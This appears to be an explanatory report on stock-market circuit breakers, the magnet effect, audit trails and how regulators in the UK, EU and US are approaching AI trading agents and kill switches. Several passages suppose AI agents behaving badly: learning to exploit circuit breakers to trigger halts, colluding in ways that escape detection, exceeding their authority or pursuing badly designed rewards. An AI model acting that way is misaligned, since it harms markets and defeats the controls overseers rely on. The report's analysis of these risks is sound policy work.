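Suppose trading halts when the market has fallen 7%, and bad news alone would lower it by 5.8%. Once the fall passes 5%, anxious investors start selling before the halt, and their sales add 0.6 points for each point of the total fall beyond 5%. The fall then reaches 7% and triggers a halt, which the news alone would not have caused. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

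On 4 January 2016, a rule took effect in China that paused trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The index fell by 5% that day, then reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached 7% about two minutes after the pause ended, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule from the following day. Because the thresholds were only two points apart, investors who waited after the first pause risked being unable to sell until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell quickly. They also had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency.

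Statistical studies disagree about whether prices accelerate as they approach a limit, which is known as the magnet effect. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no share could move more than 7% in a day, and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which matters more here. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to an auction of a few minutes. The length of the interruption might explain the difference, because a trader who can sell again in five minutes loses little by waiting. The effect is also hard to isolate, because a price close to its limit has already moved a long way, and whatever moved it may still be at work.

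A working group of exchanges and other firms reviewed the US halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. Some of the reviewers ran the halts they were judging, and there were no comparable days without halts. Still, the US thresholds of 7% and 13% are far enough apart that the market isn't close to a second halt after the first, which lasts only 15 minutes. On this evidence, a halt is least likely to cause a rush if it is short and the next threshold is far away.

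Halting one market while a related one stays open is a separate danger, as the pause in sterling futures in 2016 may have shown.

### Records for reconstruction

US regulators took almost five months to publish their main findings on the 2010 crash, partly because no single database held all the orders. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records each order from its arrival to its completion or cancellation. After objections about privacy, the SEC exempted brokers in February 2025 from supplying customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

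EU firms must also tell regulators which person or algorithm decided on each trade and which one carried it out. To do this, a firm has to know which algorithms it runs. Most of the ten firms in the FCA review kept a complete list of their algorithms, and the best lists gave each one's purpose, owner, authorised operators and limits. Some firms left out the authorised operators.

These records suit programs that follow fixed rules, because investigators can read the rules. They are less useful for a model that learns. An audit trail may show that a fund bought 10,000 shares at 10:02, but not whether the fund's model forecast a rise or had learned to cause one. To find out, investigators would need the version of the model that was running, the data it received and its forecast. They could then run the saved model again with one input changed. If the fund randomised some of its orders to measure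 their effect, investigators would also need to know which ones.

### Controls that carry over

**Limits outside the model.** A limit works on any forecaster if separate software enforces it and the model can't alter that software. A home-buying company could cap the number of homes it buys in each city per week, and how far its offers exceed an independent valuation. Telling a language model to stay below $1 million is much weaker, because the model has to interpret and remember the instruction. Caps should apply to hourly or daily totals as well as to each action, so that a system can't get round them by splitting a large trade.

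A firm can start with a forecasting system that only advises, then let it act with approval, and later let it act alone within a limit that rises over time. UK finance seems to be near the start of this process. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents. Of these firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% let them act within preset rules, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents carrying out trades within a year.

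If a fund raised the limit of whichever forecaster was most accurate last month, it would reward influence as well as skill, as the earlier fund did when it copied its best performers. It would be safer to judge accuracy on forecasts that the fund didn't trade on, and to measure feedback separately by randomising some orders at each new size.

**Monitoring across firms.** Firms that each stay within their own limits can together move a price much further than any one of them would alone. Suppose ten firms may each buy up to 5% of a share's daily volume, and all ten buy on the same signal. With a daily volatility of 2% and a constant of 1, the square-root rule gives a price impact of about 0.45% for one firm's order and 1.4% for all ten combined. Each firm's records show only its own modest order, so only someone who can see all the orders can tell that they are related.

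Market regulators can already do some of this. In his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said the regulator receives a billion rows of data a day and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring. Such data can show that firms are placing the same orders, but not whether those orders have a shared cause. To know that ten firms might sell together tomorrow, a regulator would need to know which models they use and the losses at which they stop.

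### Where the comparison weakens

An exchange can halt trading because every order in its market passes through it. Lending decisions, medical treatments and purchases by AI agents don't pass through any single point where they could be halted. If 200 hospitals used the same faulty model for treatment advice, its supplier might be able to switch it off everywhere, but only if the supplier still ran the software and someone had reported the fault to it.

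A circuit breaker needs a reference price, a number that changes every second and shows roughly what is normal. A hospital has no equivalent, but it could watch the share of patients for whom its model recommends treatment. If that share is usually 60%, a fall to 40% in a week with 100 patients would almost certainly not be chance. But the alarm would show only that treatment had changed. It would also go off if the model correctly found unnecessary treatments, and it would never go off if the model confirmed a harmful habit, because the share would stay the same.

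A firm can usually sell what it bought by mistake, but a surgeon can't reverse an operation. When an action can't be reversed, a delay beforehand is more useful than a halt afterwards, though the delay can harm a patient who is urgently ill. Halting a system can also cause harm. A firm that pauses its trading program keeps its present holdings, but a hospital that stops using its model still has to decide how to treat its patients, so it needs another rule ready.

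**Systems that keep changing.** RTS 6 requires a new test after a material change to an algorithm, and the FCA found that some firms hadn't written down what counts as a material change. This is harder to define for a model that retrains every night. A firm can freeze the model between approved versions, which makes it slower to adapt, or it can run automatic tests on every version and accept that the tests will miss some problems.

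The model may also come from an outside supplier, as did 53% of the AI systems that firms in the same survey considered most important. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of suppliers' systems, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A supplier's update could change a forecaster's behaviour even if the firm using it had changed nothing.

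A system that learns could also learn to exploit the controls. A program that profits from falling prices might discover that slightly more selling near a threshold triggers a halt, or makes others sell because they fear one. Dou and colleagues' planning programs learned to exploit other investors' habits in a similar way. This remains a conjecture, because nobody seems to have tested trading programs that learn in a market with circuit breakers.

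### Regulators on AI agents

In June 2026, Breeden argued that the question had widened from whether firms use their models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. These were questions for research, including Project Logos, not proposals for rules. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

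Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, so they work whether people or programs caused the fall. To halt only AI trading, exchanges would have to identify which orders came from AI. If AI agents had become important market makers, turning them all off might remove buyers while prices were falling.

Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". Someone who spends 30 seconds on each order can check 960 in an eight-hour day, and Knight's router averaged more trades than that per second. A person can still approve the limits, the model and any exception.

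In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how firms' use of AI models might threaten financial stability (Hall, 2024). Global Trading's article of the same title reports that Hall feared trading agents might collude in ways that escape detection or make market swings worse, and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, and Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, summarises the concern as collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity. Simulations offer some support for all three, but records from real markets do not yet show AI agents causing any of them.

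The committee as a whole took a similar view that month. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks agents are so far used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions, and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as its owner intended. Firms would need to establish which system began a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

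International bodies have focused on how each firm manages its AI. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, opened a consultation on 12 sound practices covering areas including management oversight, testing and incident handling. In November, the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use agents in financial services in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

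US regulators have mostly applied their existing rules. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that their obligations are the same whether or not they use AI. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have restricted how brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, also treats its rules as technology-neutral, but its December 2025 oversight report listed risks from AI agents, such as acting without human approval, exceeding their authority and pursuing badly designed rewards.

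### Are the existing rules enough?

The argument for technology-neutral rules is that an order has the same effect on the market whoever or whatever sent it. A price limit blocks a bad order whether it comes from a person, a simple program or a neural network, and regulators don't have to define AI or keep updating the definition. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that RTS 6 never mentions AI, yet ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments. Linklaters reports that ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

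UK regulators have largely accepted this argument. Rathi said in the same speech that legislation "will never keep up" with the technology. Wiles, in *FCA speaks on regulation in the age of AI*, takes the speech to mean that the FCA still thinks existing frameworks can manage the risks. A review of AI in retail finance for the FCA also declined to recommend AI-specific regulation, according to Freshfields (2026). In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* argued that firms' own controls and existing supervision could help reduce the risks of banks and insurers using AI, including agents, in their main financial decisions.

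The risk had also not yet materialised. Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall said the Bank's job was to watch for unexpected developments and respond if needed. Hall's warning in November 2026 concerned what AI agents could do, so it doesn't contradict the earlier testimony. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still didn't let AI decide on trades by itself that month, according to 凤凰网.

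The argument's weakness is that the existing rules mostly apply to one firm at a time. They are based on the assumption that a market is safe if every firm controls its own systems, which the Flash Crash and August 2007 give good reason to doubt. They also depend on somebody at the firm being able to answer for each decision. The trade body UK Finance (2025) warned that an error in one agent can spread through others until nobody can easily find its source or say who is responsible. It also warned that regulators' expectations of human involvement were unclear. Breeden thinks the present frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

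Waiting for evidence is reasonable if regulators can respond faster than firms adopt the technology. The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in April, citing its simulations and its work on herding. The committee on which Hall sits had said that month that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly.

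Some of the delay has come from not using existing powers. The UK can already regulate technology companies that the financial system depends on. The three largest suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the October survey. In April 2026, the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". The government said it expected to choose the first companies to regulate by the end of the year.
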